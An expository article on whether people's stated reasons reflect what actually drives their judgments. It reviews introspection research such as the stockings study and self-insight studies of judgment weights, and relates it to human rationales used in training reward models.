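# Whether people's stated reasons reflect what drives their judgments

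## What a stated reason is and how it can be wrong

A stated reason is the explanation a person gives for one of their own choices or judgments. People give these explanations readily and usually sincerely. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about how well the explanations match what produced the choice. The question has recently become practical because developers of language models collect human comparisons between answers, often with written explanations, and some researchers now train models on the explanations as well as the choices.

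In an invented example, a rater (someone who labels data or compares model answers, for pay or on request) reads two answers to a question about how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator. One answer is three paragraphs long and the other is two sentences, but both give the same correct figure. She picks the long one and writes "more accurate" as her reason. She did not check the figure and would not have noticed if it were wrong. If the lengths had been swapped, she would have picked the other answer.

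Her pick becomes a preference label, a record of which of two answers a rater judged better. Her note is a rationale, a reason recorded with a judgment, either as highlighted text or in the person's own words. Developers use many such labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the scores to train another model or to select among its answers. *R-Align* (2026), a paper on training reward models to reason better, describes the usual design as compressing varied human judgments into a single number, with the risk that the model overweights length or formatting. If many raters choose as this one did, long answers will score well.

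### What "why did you choose that?" can ask for

Whether her note is wrong depends on the question it answers. Someone who asks "Why did you choose that?" may want the cause of the choice, which here was length. They may instead want the consideration that she took to count in the answer's favor, which may well have been its accuracy. Or they may want a justification, something that makes the long answer the better one whatever led her to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) makes the same distinctions using Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is the consideration that moves him, and his belief in it explains the killing. But she is faithful, so her supposed infidelity does not count in favor of killing her.

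In ordinary English, "reason" can mean either what explains a choice or the consideration the person acted on. In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, Sandis (2015) points out that the color of a package can be the reason why a shopper chose a product without being the shopper's reason for choosing it, just as a disease can be the reason for a cow's death though the cow had no reason for dying. In one of his examples, Frank hires Arno over Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. The belief is false and comes from a gender bias that Frank does not know about. Frank correctly reports the consideration he acted on, and a colleague who traces the decision to the bias is also correct.

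The rater may be in Frank's position. Perhaps the length made the long answer look more accurate, and she acted on that impression. Or perhaps length drew her to the answer directly, and accuracy came to mind only when a box on the form asked for a reason. She would write the same two words either way. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, pulls such possibilities apart with three imagined shoppers, each of whom takes the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and explains that it was the brightest:

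- Sylvia really did believe that the pair was the brightest and chose it for that reason. Her explanation is accurate, though her belief about the stockings is false.
- Roberto took the pair because of where it lay on the table, and brightness entered only when someone asked him to explain.
- Swati also chose by position, but she hears the question as a request for a justification, and offers the kind of thing that generally makes stockings worth choosing.

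Only Roberto confabulates, meaning that he sincerely gives an explanation that is not based on what happened. Swati's answer is still poor, because the pairs were identical, so brightness could not justify her choice either.

### Drivers

A factor drives a judgment if changing that factor would have changed the judgment. This idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held in 1973 that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that such conditionals are evaluated by holding the past fixed until just before the change, then letting events run forward. For the rater, this means keeping the question, her mood and the content of both answers the same, changing the answers' lengths, and asking which one she would pick.

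The alteration has to be specific. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a woman who took 80 milligrams of the cholesterol drug Lipitor every day for three years and developed diabetes. Asking whether the drug caused her diabetes could mean comparing the drug with no drug, 80 milligrams with 40, or three years with two, and each comparison may have a different answer. Similarly, whether length drives a judgment between two answers can depend on whether the alteration swaps their lengths or only cuts a sentence from the longer one.

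The long answer's actual accuracy did not drive her judgment, because she would have missed an error in it, but her impression of its accuracy may have. Sandis makes a parallel point about fancy packaging, which sells a product by leading buyers to think the contents are good. So "it seemed more accurate" could be a true report of what influenced her, even though "it was more accurate" is not. Someone who wants to know which features of an answer lead raters to prefer it would still need to know about the length.

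The definition gives odd results in some cases. Suppose a more careful rater picks an answer that is both longer and more accurate, and either advantage would have been enough for him. Removing just one of them wouldn't change his choice, so neither passes the test alone, although together they determined it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A related problem, preemption, arises when a backup cause would have produced the same result. In the standard example, two assassins take aim, and the second holds fire only because he sees the first pull the trigger, so the victim would have died without the first shot. Similarly, a rater who goes by length, and checks facts only when the lengths are close, may pick a longer answer that he would otherwise have picked for its accuracy. Lewis dealt with preemption by tracing a chain of dependence from the shot through the bullet in flight to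 the death, but the steps inside a person's judgment are much harder to trace.

People are also inconsistent and may choose differently from one day to the next. Lewis's later version of the definition allows for this by defining a cause as something without which the effect would have been much less likely. This version is probably more usable for human judgments.

### How a stated reason fails

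A stated reason can omit a driver, as the rater's note omits length. It can name something that was not a driver, as her note does if "accurate" refers to the facts in the answer. It can also misstate how much a real driver mattered. A rater who writes "mainly accuracy, length a little" names both factors but still misleads the reader if length decided nearly all of her close calls.

A stated reason can leave out some factors without being faulty. A choice depends on many conditions that don't belong in a rationale, such as that the page loaded and that the rater reads English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that talk of a person's reason nearly always simplifies. For example, somebody who vacuums early because there will be no time later is also relying on the fact that the house needs vacuuming. An omission matters when the missing factor, such as length, would change what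 the reader concludes.

One way an honest and sensible explanation can be wrong about the cause of a decision is by citing a consideration that the person had but did not act on. The person with the vacuum cleaner may know that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor, and may see both as reasons to vacuum early. If only the thought of annoying the neighbor led them to vacuum early, then "I won't have time later" cites a real consideration that did not cause the decision.

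None of these failures is a lie. A rater lies if she knows she skimmed but writes "more accurate" because the guidelines tell her to reward accuracy. Bortolotti uses "confabulation" only for stories that the teller believes. She also defines it by the teller's lack of grounds for the explanation, so a confabulated explanation can be true by luck. An experimenter can establish that length drove the choice without learning whether the rater knew it.

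### Ways to check a stated reason

The most direct way to check a stated reason is to change the factor it names and see whether the judgment changes. This works best when an editor can change that factor alone. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining the preferences of reward models, requires each candidate explanation to describe one behavior that a small edit could add or remove. The explanations must address why the model prefers a response, not which response is actually better. A researcher can rescore the edited pair with the same reward model as often as needed. A person, however, remembers the first showing or has changed slightly by the second, so experimenters often compare groups of people instead, which gives an average effect.

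An average effect does not identify the cause of one person's choice. Suppose that an experimenter shows a large number of raters the same two answers, and assigns them at random to see the first answer in a long or a short version. When it is long, 60 percent choose it; when it is short, 40 percent do. Length clearly matters to some of them. Now consider one rater who saw the long version and chose it. Would she have rejected the short version? Dawid and Musio call the probability that she would have the probability of causation, PC, and show that data of this kind only place it between two bounds:

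1 − 1/RR ≤ PC ≤ Pr(rejects | short) / Pr(chooses | long)

The risk ratio (RR) is the rate of choosing the long version divided by the rate of choosing the short one. A lower bound below 0 counts as 0, and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1. Here RR is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the lower bound is one third. The upper bound is 0.6/0.6 = 1.

Both extremes describe possible populations. In one, 40 percent of raters choose the answer at either length, 20 percent choose it only when it is long, and 40 percent never choose it. Length then drove a third of those who picked the long version. In the other, 60 percent choose the answer only when it is long and 40 percent only when it is short, so length drove everybody's choice. The experiment would produce the same two percentages in both populations, and adding raters would not distinguish them, because nobody can observe the same person choosing under both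 conditions at the same moment. The calculation also assumes that the rater in question resembles those in the experiment. A risk ratio above 2 would at least put the probability that length drove the rater's choice above one half. Evidence about the steps in between, such as how long each rater spent on the answer, might narrow the bounds, but *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that the gain can be modest even under ideal conditions.

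A different approach is to estimate the weight of a factor from many choices by one person. A simple model might be:

log-odds of choosing A over B = w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in accuracy)

Her fitted weights are the values of w₁ and w₂ that best predict a few hundred of her choices. An investigator can compare them with her reported weights, the importance she says each factor had. This is the natural check for wrong importance, which a single edit cannot reveal. Its weakness is that the answers' features do not vary independently. If the longer answers in her batch were usually more accurate too, very different pairs of weights will predict her choices about equally well. If they also had more headings, and headings were what she liked, the fit will attribute her preference to length. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Dawid and Musio illustrate it with a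 doctor who prefers to give one treatment to sicker patients, which makes a simple comparison of outcomes misleading. A fitted weight also describes many choices together, so a rater with a tiny weight on length may still have let length decide the one case where the answers were otherwise equal.

An experimenter can also swap a rater's choice, giving her the answer she rejected as if it were the one she picked, and ask her why she picked it. If she doesn't notice the swap and praises something that only the rejected answer contains, her explanation cannot be a report of what drove her original choice. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006) compared the wording of explanations for swapped and unswapped choices and found very few differences. If people explained their real choices from a memory of the cause, we would expect some difference, because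 they have no such memory for a choice they never made. The similarity suggests that they don't explain their real choices this way, but it doesn't prove it, since accurate and invented explanations could use the same words. A swap also doesn't reveal what drove the original choice.

### Why a false rationale matters

A rater's rationale is supposed to help developers learn preferences by explaining the choice that the label records. When a rater picks a long answer, the label doesn't show whether the reason was length or accuracy. If the reason was length, a true rationale would let a developer discount the choice or correct for it. The note "more accurate" instead makes a preference for length look like evidence of a preference for accuracy.

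The error can also pass into training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, start from records that each hold a query, two responses, a human rationale and a preference label. They use a language model to break the rationale into a checklist of separate points, which they treat as ground truth. They then train a reward model that writes out its own reasons before giving a verdict, and reward it by the product

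R_final = R_rationale × R_outcome

where R_outcome is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise, and R_rationale rises as the model's reasons match the checklist. Apply this to the question about rice. A model that picks the long answer "because it is longer" has found the driver, matches nothing on the checklist and earns zero. A model that picks it "because it is more accurate" earns the reward. Wang and colleagues did inspect 93 of the checklists and found them faithful to the original rationales, but that is a check on whether the list matches what the rater wrote, and the rater's own error would survive it.

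Their worked example is more reassuring. The task was to write short advertisements for a product called Tips with a limit of 100, which the raters took to mean characters. According to the human checklist, one response leaves out the product's name and exceeds the limit. Anyone can verify both points by reading and counting, and they are good reasons to prefer the other response even if the rater was actually responding to its tidy layout. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, assess whether the rationales that reward models generate are valid and consistent with the verdict, without any human explanation to compare them with. That may be enough for a developer who wants a model to recognize good answers, but one who wants to know what the raters themselves prefer, or what they will choose next time, needs to know what drove their judgments.

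## Whether people can observe the causes of their own judgments

The simplest way to find out what drove a rater's judgment is to ask her, and her answer is most useful if she knows something about the cause that other people cannot easily find out. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that she usually doesn't. They accepted that a person knows what she is attending to, feeling and planning better than an onlooker would. But they thought people learn little or nothing through introspection about how something in a situation affects their response to it, such as how a job applicant's looks affect an interviewer's liking for the applicant. By introspection they meant a way of learning about one's own mind that other people do not have. On their view, people explain a judgment by asking what would plausibly cause a judgment of that kind, and they mostly take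 the answer from theories shared in their culture.

If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. His answer may still be right. They expect reports to be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice, seems likely to have that effect, and few other causes seem plausible. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the correct reason. They expect errors to be common when the real cause seems irrelevant or too small, such as the order in which objects appear, a contrast with the previous object, or a friendly gesture that somebody failed to make. The order in which a rater reads two answers is a cause of this kind.

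### The experiments

Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier work and added a series of small studies. In each, they changed one part of a situation for some participants, measured whether the change affected responses, and asked people about its influence.

In the best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson ran what appeared to be a consumer survey in a shop. Interviewers asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect. In a companion study, 378 people judged four different nightgowns and also chose the rightmost one disproportionately often. Nisbett and Wilson found the position effect by accident, while trying and failing to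 influence people with the smell of the garments.

The lower bound on the probability of causation, 1 − 1/RR, gives a rough idea of how many of the denials were wrong. Because the pairs were identical, the risk ratio (RR) for a pair being chosen on the far right rather than the far left is almost 4, so the bound is almost three quarters. Most of the people who took the rightmost pair would therefore probably have passed over that same pair at the other end. A ratio from 52 people is imprecise, but it is hard to see how all of these shoppers could have been right that position made no difference.

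In another study, 81 male students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Eight such pairs raised the average frequency of the target answers, such as "Tide," from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When asked directly whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third said they probably had.

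A third may not be as low as it sounds. The pairs doubled the chance of a target answer, so as few as half of the students who gave one may have owed it to the pairs, and the rest would have been right to deny an influence. The variation between words is harder to explain. For each target, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 percent. For some words no student reported the cue's influence, and for others far more students reported an influence than the cue had probably affected.

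People also got the direction of an influence wrong. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent and who acted either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for him had affected their ratings of these features. The students who saw the cold version said instead that these features had made them like him less. The experiment clearly contradicts the denials, but it is weaker evidence against the second claim, because an accent that had come to irritate a viewer might then have lowered her opinion of the teacher a little further.

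Other participants reported influences that the researchers could not detect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions omitted a description of the baby's messy crib, some omitted a description of the baby, and some omitted both. Neither passage changed the average rating of the extract's emotional impact by as much as 0.10 points on a 7-point scale. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the crib passage said it had added to the impact. Students who had not read the passages predicted almost the same effects that the others reported.

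This evidence is weaker than that from the stocking study. The passage may have moved some readers and put others off, leaving the average unchanged, or the scale may have been too coarse to detect a small effect. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that participants may have sensed that the experimenter expected an influence. In a similar study, students watched a film while a power saw ran outside, and 55 percent said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, although it had no detectable effect. An out-of-focus picture had no effect either, and most students correctly said so.

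Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose these situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the studies cannot be used to estimate how often people misidentify causes in everyday life. But their own predictions were no more accurate than their participants' reports. Most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to be irrelevant had an effect. This fits their theory rather well, since it suggests that the psychologists were relying on the same ideas about plausible causes as everyone else.

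### Comparing people with observers

Correct reports do not by themselves show introspection, because a person might have guessed well. Nisbett and Wilson's test is whether people explain their own judgments better than observers who know the relevant facts about the situation. Nisbett and Bellows (1977) ran this test with women who read a long application for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five factors independently: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. The observers never saw the application and instead answered general questions, such as how knowing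 that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

The table gives the correlations for each judgment.

| Judgment | Women's reports and observers' predictions | Women's reports and actual effects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy toward clients | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The women accurately reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' predictions matched the actual effects more closely, with a correlation of .98. On the other judgments, the women's reports were close to useless, and the observers did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same theories, which are accurate for intelligence but inaccurate for liking. They proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers given a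 general description of the situation.

The test reveals little about introspection when observers are nearly perfect. If anyone can guess that a superb academic record makes an applicant seem intelligent, introspection can hardly improve on the guess. The other three judgments are more informative, because private knowledge could have made people more accurate there and apparently did not. But each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. By the usual formula, a correlation of .11 across five points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.86 to .90, which is too wide to support a conclusion of "no accuracy".

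Averaging also hides differences between people. Suppose the coffee spill makes half the readers like the applicant more, because she seems human, and the other half like her less by the same amount, and that every reader correctly reports the effect on herself. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be zero. An analysis of the averages would show nothing for introspection to explain, even though each reader knew something about herself that she could not have learned from any general theory.

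Smith and Miller made this objection in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978) and reanalyzed the data from Nisbett and Bellows. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), they compared each woman's ratings with her own reports and found small but significant correlations. Women who said that a factor had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. Smith and Miller took this as clear evidence of access to mental processes.

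This finding is evidence that the reports contained something personal, but that could have come from people observing their own responses rather than from introspection. A woman who remembers rating the applicant as very likable, and is then asked how the applicant's good looks affected that rating, may infer that they must have raised it. An observer who knew her rating could make the same inference. To distinguish introspection from this kind of self-observation, a study needs observers who see the person's responses as well as the situation. The observers in the original study did not see the responses.

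Smith and Miller also objected that the theory could not be proved wrong, since Nisbett and Wilson attributed incorrect reports to people's bad theories about their own judgments and correct reports to good ones. This seems only partly fair, because Nisbett and Wilson did make a prediction that could have failed, that observers would explain participants' judgments as accurately as the participants themselves. But they weakened it by allowing that a person may do better because she knows her past reactions or what she was paying attention to. They counted this as knowledge of mental "content" rather than "process," which leaves it unclear what result would show access to a process.

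Later studies asked each person for many judgments, so that researchers could estimate what influenced that person in particular. MacCoun reviews several of them, and they disagree:

- White (1980) asked people how much they liked 32 fictitious individuals and how each piece of information had affected them. People who reported immediately after each judgment were more accurate on three of the traits than people who reported a week later. The difference disappeared when White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had.
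- Wright and Rip (1981) asked 140 eleventh-grade students, and the students' parents, to rank 32 invented colleges. Each family member then estimated what mattered to themselves and to the other two. People described their own rankings significantly better than their relatives did.
- Weiss and Brown had women record their moods for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. The women's later reports of what had affected their moods differed greatly from the weights fitted to their records, and observers gave almost identical answers.
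- Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982) used a similar procedure but asked for predictors of mood, because daily records alone cannot establish causes. They obtained much the same result as Weiss and Brown.

The first two studies are good evidence against the strongest version of Nisbett and Wilson's claim. They do not quite establish introspection, because somebody who judges 32 cases can notice that her answers rise and fall with a given trait. White's comparison with delayed reports suggests that fresh memory helps, but MacCoun's own experiment did not support this. He also used 32 target persons, had some raters think aloud and others attend carefully, and collected their reports either immediately or a week later. The reports were significantly accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions.

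The mood studies instead asked people to summarize two months of small fluctuations. People could plausibly say more about a choice they had just made than about what generally affects their mood. In 2025, Morris and colleagues again compared reported and fitted weights for choices.

### What people can remember of their thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to specify when people can report their thinking from memory. In their model, people can report what they attended to if it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it from long-term memory. People who think aloud during a task can often put their current thoughts into words without changing them much. If they are asked later, they have to retrieve those thoughts and may fill gaps by inference. Some steps can't be reported even at the time, because people don't attend to them. These include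 the stages of recognizing a familiar pattern and many other steps that practice has made automatic.

An investigator who wants memories should therefore ask the person, during the task or immediately afterward, what she was thinking on that particular occasion. Asking how she usually decides makes her generalize, and asking what she would have done in other circumstances makes her speculate. A question may also supply so much background that she can answer it sensibly without consulting her memory.

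Under good conditions, people's reports can match their behavior very closely. Ericsson and Simon discuss an experiment in which people stated a rule before sorting each card. When Dulany and O'Connell replicated it, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The original experiment had seemed to show that the stated rules did not control the sorting, because people reinforced for correct placements stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48.4 percent of trials but sorted correctly more often. However, a person who doesn't know where a card goes has an even chance of being right. After correcting for guesses, Dulany and O'Connell estimated that people knew the right answer on 43.6 percent of trials, close to the rate at which they stated a suitable rule.

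In a task like this, people settle on a rule in words and then apply it. Their success shows that they can report a rule they are deliberately following. It is weaker evidence that they can report influences that never took the form of a rule, such as the position of a pair of stockings on a table.

The two camps also interpret one older experiment differently. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped. Some participants had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of these participants credited the useless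 hint and denied that the moving cord had played a part.

Nisbett and Wilson take this to mean that even the correct reports were guesses about what would help. Ericsson and Simon point to another of Maier's findings, that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint. For those who didn't mention it, the solution had come all at once. In Ericsson and Simon's account, the hint had either led these people straight to the solution or left their short-term memory too quickly for them to report it. This explains the omissions well, but it explains less well why people confidently named the wrong hint, unless they were inferring the cause, as Ericsson and Simon expect people to do when memory fails.

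Ericsson and Simon argue that most of Nisbett and Wilson's studies failed to meet their conditions, partly because too much time passed before the questions. In the stockings study, however, interviewers asked for reasons as soon as shoppers announced their choice, so delay is not a convincing objection there. A better objection is that the shoppers may never have attended to position as a reason, and so had no memory of it to report. But then the disagreement with Nisbett and Wilson is fairly small, because both pairs of researchers accept that people know what they were attending to and expect them to rely on inference when asked about causes they did not notice.

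A rater's note usually meets only some of these conditions. She writes it about one choice, soon after making it, but the form asks for her reason rather than what she was thinking. Ericsson and Simon warn that people often lack direct access, or any access, to their motives and reasons. If she thought aloud instead, a remark such as "this one also covers reheating" would be good evidence that she noticed the point, though she might have picked the same answer without noticing it.

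### What the stockings study leaves open

In the stockings study, nobody spontaneously mentioned position. This is weak evidence that introspection about decisions is untrustworthy, although people often cite the study as proof. The interviewers had asked which pair was the best quality, and position doesn't make stockings better. A shopper who knew that position had swayed her might still have talked about the weave, offering a justification as Bortolotti's Swati does. The denials under direct questioning are stronger evidence, although Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have been trying to avoid looking foolish.

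*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article about this study in the journal *Philosophy*, raises the more basic objection that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. If so, the shoppers' failure to identify the causes is not evidence that people cannot introspect on the process. The article also argues that researchers have treated reasoning and retrospection as introspection.

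The stocking study illustrates the first distinction. Nisbett and Wilson speculate that shoppers had a habit of looking around before deciding, which favored the stockings they saw last. A shopper with this habit might accurately remember examining each pair, holding off, and finding that the last pair seemed slightly finer. She could have observed all of this without observing that any pair would have seemed finer if it came last. To know that, she would have to know which pair she would have chosen if they had been arranged differently.

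The same difficulty affects any report about what drove a judgment, since whether a factor drove it depends on what the judgment would have been if that factor had been different. Participants in most of Nisbett and Wilson's studies saw only one version of the situation. Ericsson and Simon point out that these participants could not remember why they behaved differently from people in another condition, because they had never made that comparison. According to Nihm's *Self-reports on mental processes*, when people fail to identify the variable that the experimenter manipulated, we conclude that they do not understand the causes of their own behavior.

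Nisbett and Ross replied in 1980 that people are in the same position in ordinary life, where they meet a warm teacher or a cold one but never see the same teacher both ways. This is a good defense of the studies as evidence about everyday explanations. It doesn't defend the broader conclusion about introspection, because Nisbett and Ross concede that participants lacked a comparison that even the experimenters needed to detect the effect.

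The study also does not establish that a powerful unconscious mind made the choice. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks argued that research had not established the major causal role that many theories of decision making give to unconscious influences. In their reply to commentators, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, they described their target as the common belief that unconscious influences often bias our decisions. Their criticism is compatible with the position effect, because the shopper may have been fully conscious of her impression that the last pair was finer, and may have chosen it for that reason, without knowing what produced the impression.

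These objections don't undermine the narrower finding that people can sincerely deny that something affected their choice when it did, even when an interviewer asks about it by name right after they choose. Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that they have received the option they rejected, test people's explanations in another way. The narrower finding means that when raters don't mention length or order, this is poor evidence that it made no difference.

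Nisbett and Wilson also suggest a way to test whether a person's report about her own judgment is informative. An investigator can ask her which considerations matter to a typical person making the same kind of judgment, or ask her, before she sees any cases, how much weight she expects to give each consideration. If those answers predict her choices as well as her later account of them does, the investigator has learned nothing new about her from the account.

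## How well people report the weight they gave each consideration

A person can name all the considerations that influenced her judgments and still be wrong about how much each one mattered. To test this, researchers estimate her weights from many choices and compare them with the weights she reports.

### Estimating weights from choices

The investigator first picks the attributes to study, such as accuracy, clarity and length. To avoid confounding them, the investigator writes options in which they vary independently, including long answers with errors and short answers without errors.

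The next step is to collect many choices from the same person, since each choice reveals only which option she preferred. The investigator then fits a model. A common one gives each option a value by multiplying its score on each attribute by a weight and adding up the results:

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃

The difference in value between two options then determines how likely the person is to choose the first:

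Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

Here a₁ is option A's score on the first attribute, and β measures how consistently she picks the option with the higher value. If β is 0, she chooses at random. A computer searches for the values of β and the weights that best fit her choices. Researchers often rescale the weights to add up to 100.

A consideration's fitted weight depends on how much the options differ on it. If every answer in the batch has between 190 and 210 words, length will hardly affect a rater's choices, even if she cares a lot about it. The investigator should therefore ask her how much length mattered in these choices, not how much it matters to her in general.

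Suppose that a rater's weights, in an invented example, come out as follows.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reported weight | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Fitted weight | 20 | 10 | 70 |

Both rows average 33.3. Her reported weights differ from that average by 16.7, −3.3 and −13.3, and her fitted weights by −13.3, −23.3 and 36.7. Multiplying these differences in pairs and adding the products gives about −633. Dividing by 982, the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, gives a correlation of about −0.64. Her reported weights are misleading about her choices, because the attribute she ranked last mattered most.

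A correlation can also make a report look more accurate than it is. If another rater reports weights of 38, 33 and 29, and his fitted weights are 60, 30 and 10, the correlation is almost exactly 1. He has the order right, but he describes a nearly even split when accuracy had more than half the weight. The average gap between reported and fitted weights reveals this error, and is about 15 points for him and 33 for the first rater.

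### Older studies of experts and students

In a 1971 review, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people typically overstated the importance of minor considerations and understated how heavily they relied on a few major ones.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, studied two young stockbrokers with about three years' experience each. Broker A chose 11 factors as the minimum he would need to recommend a stock, and gave an elaborate rationale for each. Slovic reduced each factor to two levels, such as high or low yield. Every combination would have made 2,048 companies, so Slovic used a balanced set of 128. The brokers rated all 128 on a nine-point scale, then divided 100 points among the factors by importance.

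Slovic found that ten of the 11 factors had a statistically detectable effect on Broker A's ratings, six on their own and four only in combination with other factors. Testing only for separate effects would have suggested that he used fewer factors than he thought. Yield, for example, made almost no difference on average because he preferred a high yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising. Some of these combinations may be flukes, since 11 factors form 55 pairs and a few would pass the usual test by chance, but two of them appeared in almost the same form in both brokers' ratings.

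When Slovic showed Broker A graphs of three combinations of factors, the broker gave a sensible explanation for each. He said, for example, that a high yield compensates for poor earnings but is a bad sign in a company that ought to be investing in growth. He may have known this all along, but because he gave the explanation only after seeing the pattern, it is poor evidence that he did.

The accuracy of the brokers' reported weights depends on the measure. Compared with how far the average rating moved when each factor changed, Broker A's weights were extremely close and Broker B's were less accurate. Compared with the share of the variation in ratings that each factor accounted for, both brokers' weights were far off. That share depends on the square of the change in the average rating, which exaggerates the difference between major and minor factors. For Broker A, a stock's near-term prospects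 moved the average rating about five times as far as the trend in its recent low prices (2.17 points against 0.45), but accounted for about 22 times as much variation (33.4 percent against 1.5).

The apparent tendency to overstate minor considerations may therefore come partly from the choice of measure. Slovic preferred the first measure partly because it agreed better with the brokers' reports, and he assumed that experts should have some insight into their weights. That seems reasonable, but the agreement then can't also be evidence that they have this insight.

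People may also know their weights better than they can express them in numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could often pick out their own fitted weights from among other people's. Recognizing weights is easier than stating them, because someone who knows only that she cares unusually little about price can rule out most of the alternatives, but it still requires some knowledge of one's own weights.

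*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a similar test with 32 British family doctors, who tried to identify their own prescribing policies among those of other doctors. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the policies fitted to their decisions. If the doctors had held firm beliefs about how they prescribed, we would expect them to recognize their stated policies more easily than the fitted ones. Perhaps the stated policies were only rough attempts to describe their prescribing in numbers.

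Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes this kind of research as trying to recover a model of the same person twice, once from her choices and once from her own description of how she chooses. A mismatch between the two models may therefore come from poor self-knowledge, a poorly fitted model, or a badly designed question.

### Choices between homes and between films

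In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues tried to reduce both sources of error. They ran five studies with 1,144 participants after exclusions. Of these, 723 were "deciders," who made choices and explained them, and 421 were observers, who tried to explain a decider's choices. In two studies, deciders chose between hypothetical homes to rent, which differed on nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they chose between real films that differed on nine attributes, such as plot and cinematography, and later had to watch the trailer for one of their picks. Every decider made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each.

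Earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Morris and colleagues allowed for three common shortcuts:

- relying on a single attribute
- giving equal weight to every attribute that one considers at all
- noting only which option is better on each attribute, and not by how much

These shortcuts yield six possible methods, including the full weighted sum. Only 40 percent of deciders used the full weighted sum. When Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choosers, it correctly identified the shortcuts for more than 80 percent of them and recovered their weights almost perfectly.

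After the 100 choices, deciders rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones they had cared about at all, and picked the one they had used most. They also read a description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done. The table compares their reports with the fitted models.

| | Homes (same choices for everyone) | Homes (new choices for each person) | Films |
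|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deciders | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Counting only the three highest-weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second and third rows of correlations are checks on two ways the headline figures could mislead. About half the people choosing homes, and 15 percent of those choosing films, used a single attribute, so they could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. People might also score well by knowing which attributes they had ignored, without knowing much about the ones they had used. The correlations fell in both checks but remained substantial, though a correlation of 0.42 for films means people's reports could still be quite inaccurate.

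The scores for weights do not really settle the older question of whether people think they use more considerations than they do. Morris and colleagues combined the three kinds of report in proportion to how probable each method was. So someone who chose homes by size alone but rated several attributes as important could still score well if she picked size as the attribute she had used most. Morris and colleagues report that other ways of analyzing the weights gave similar results.

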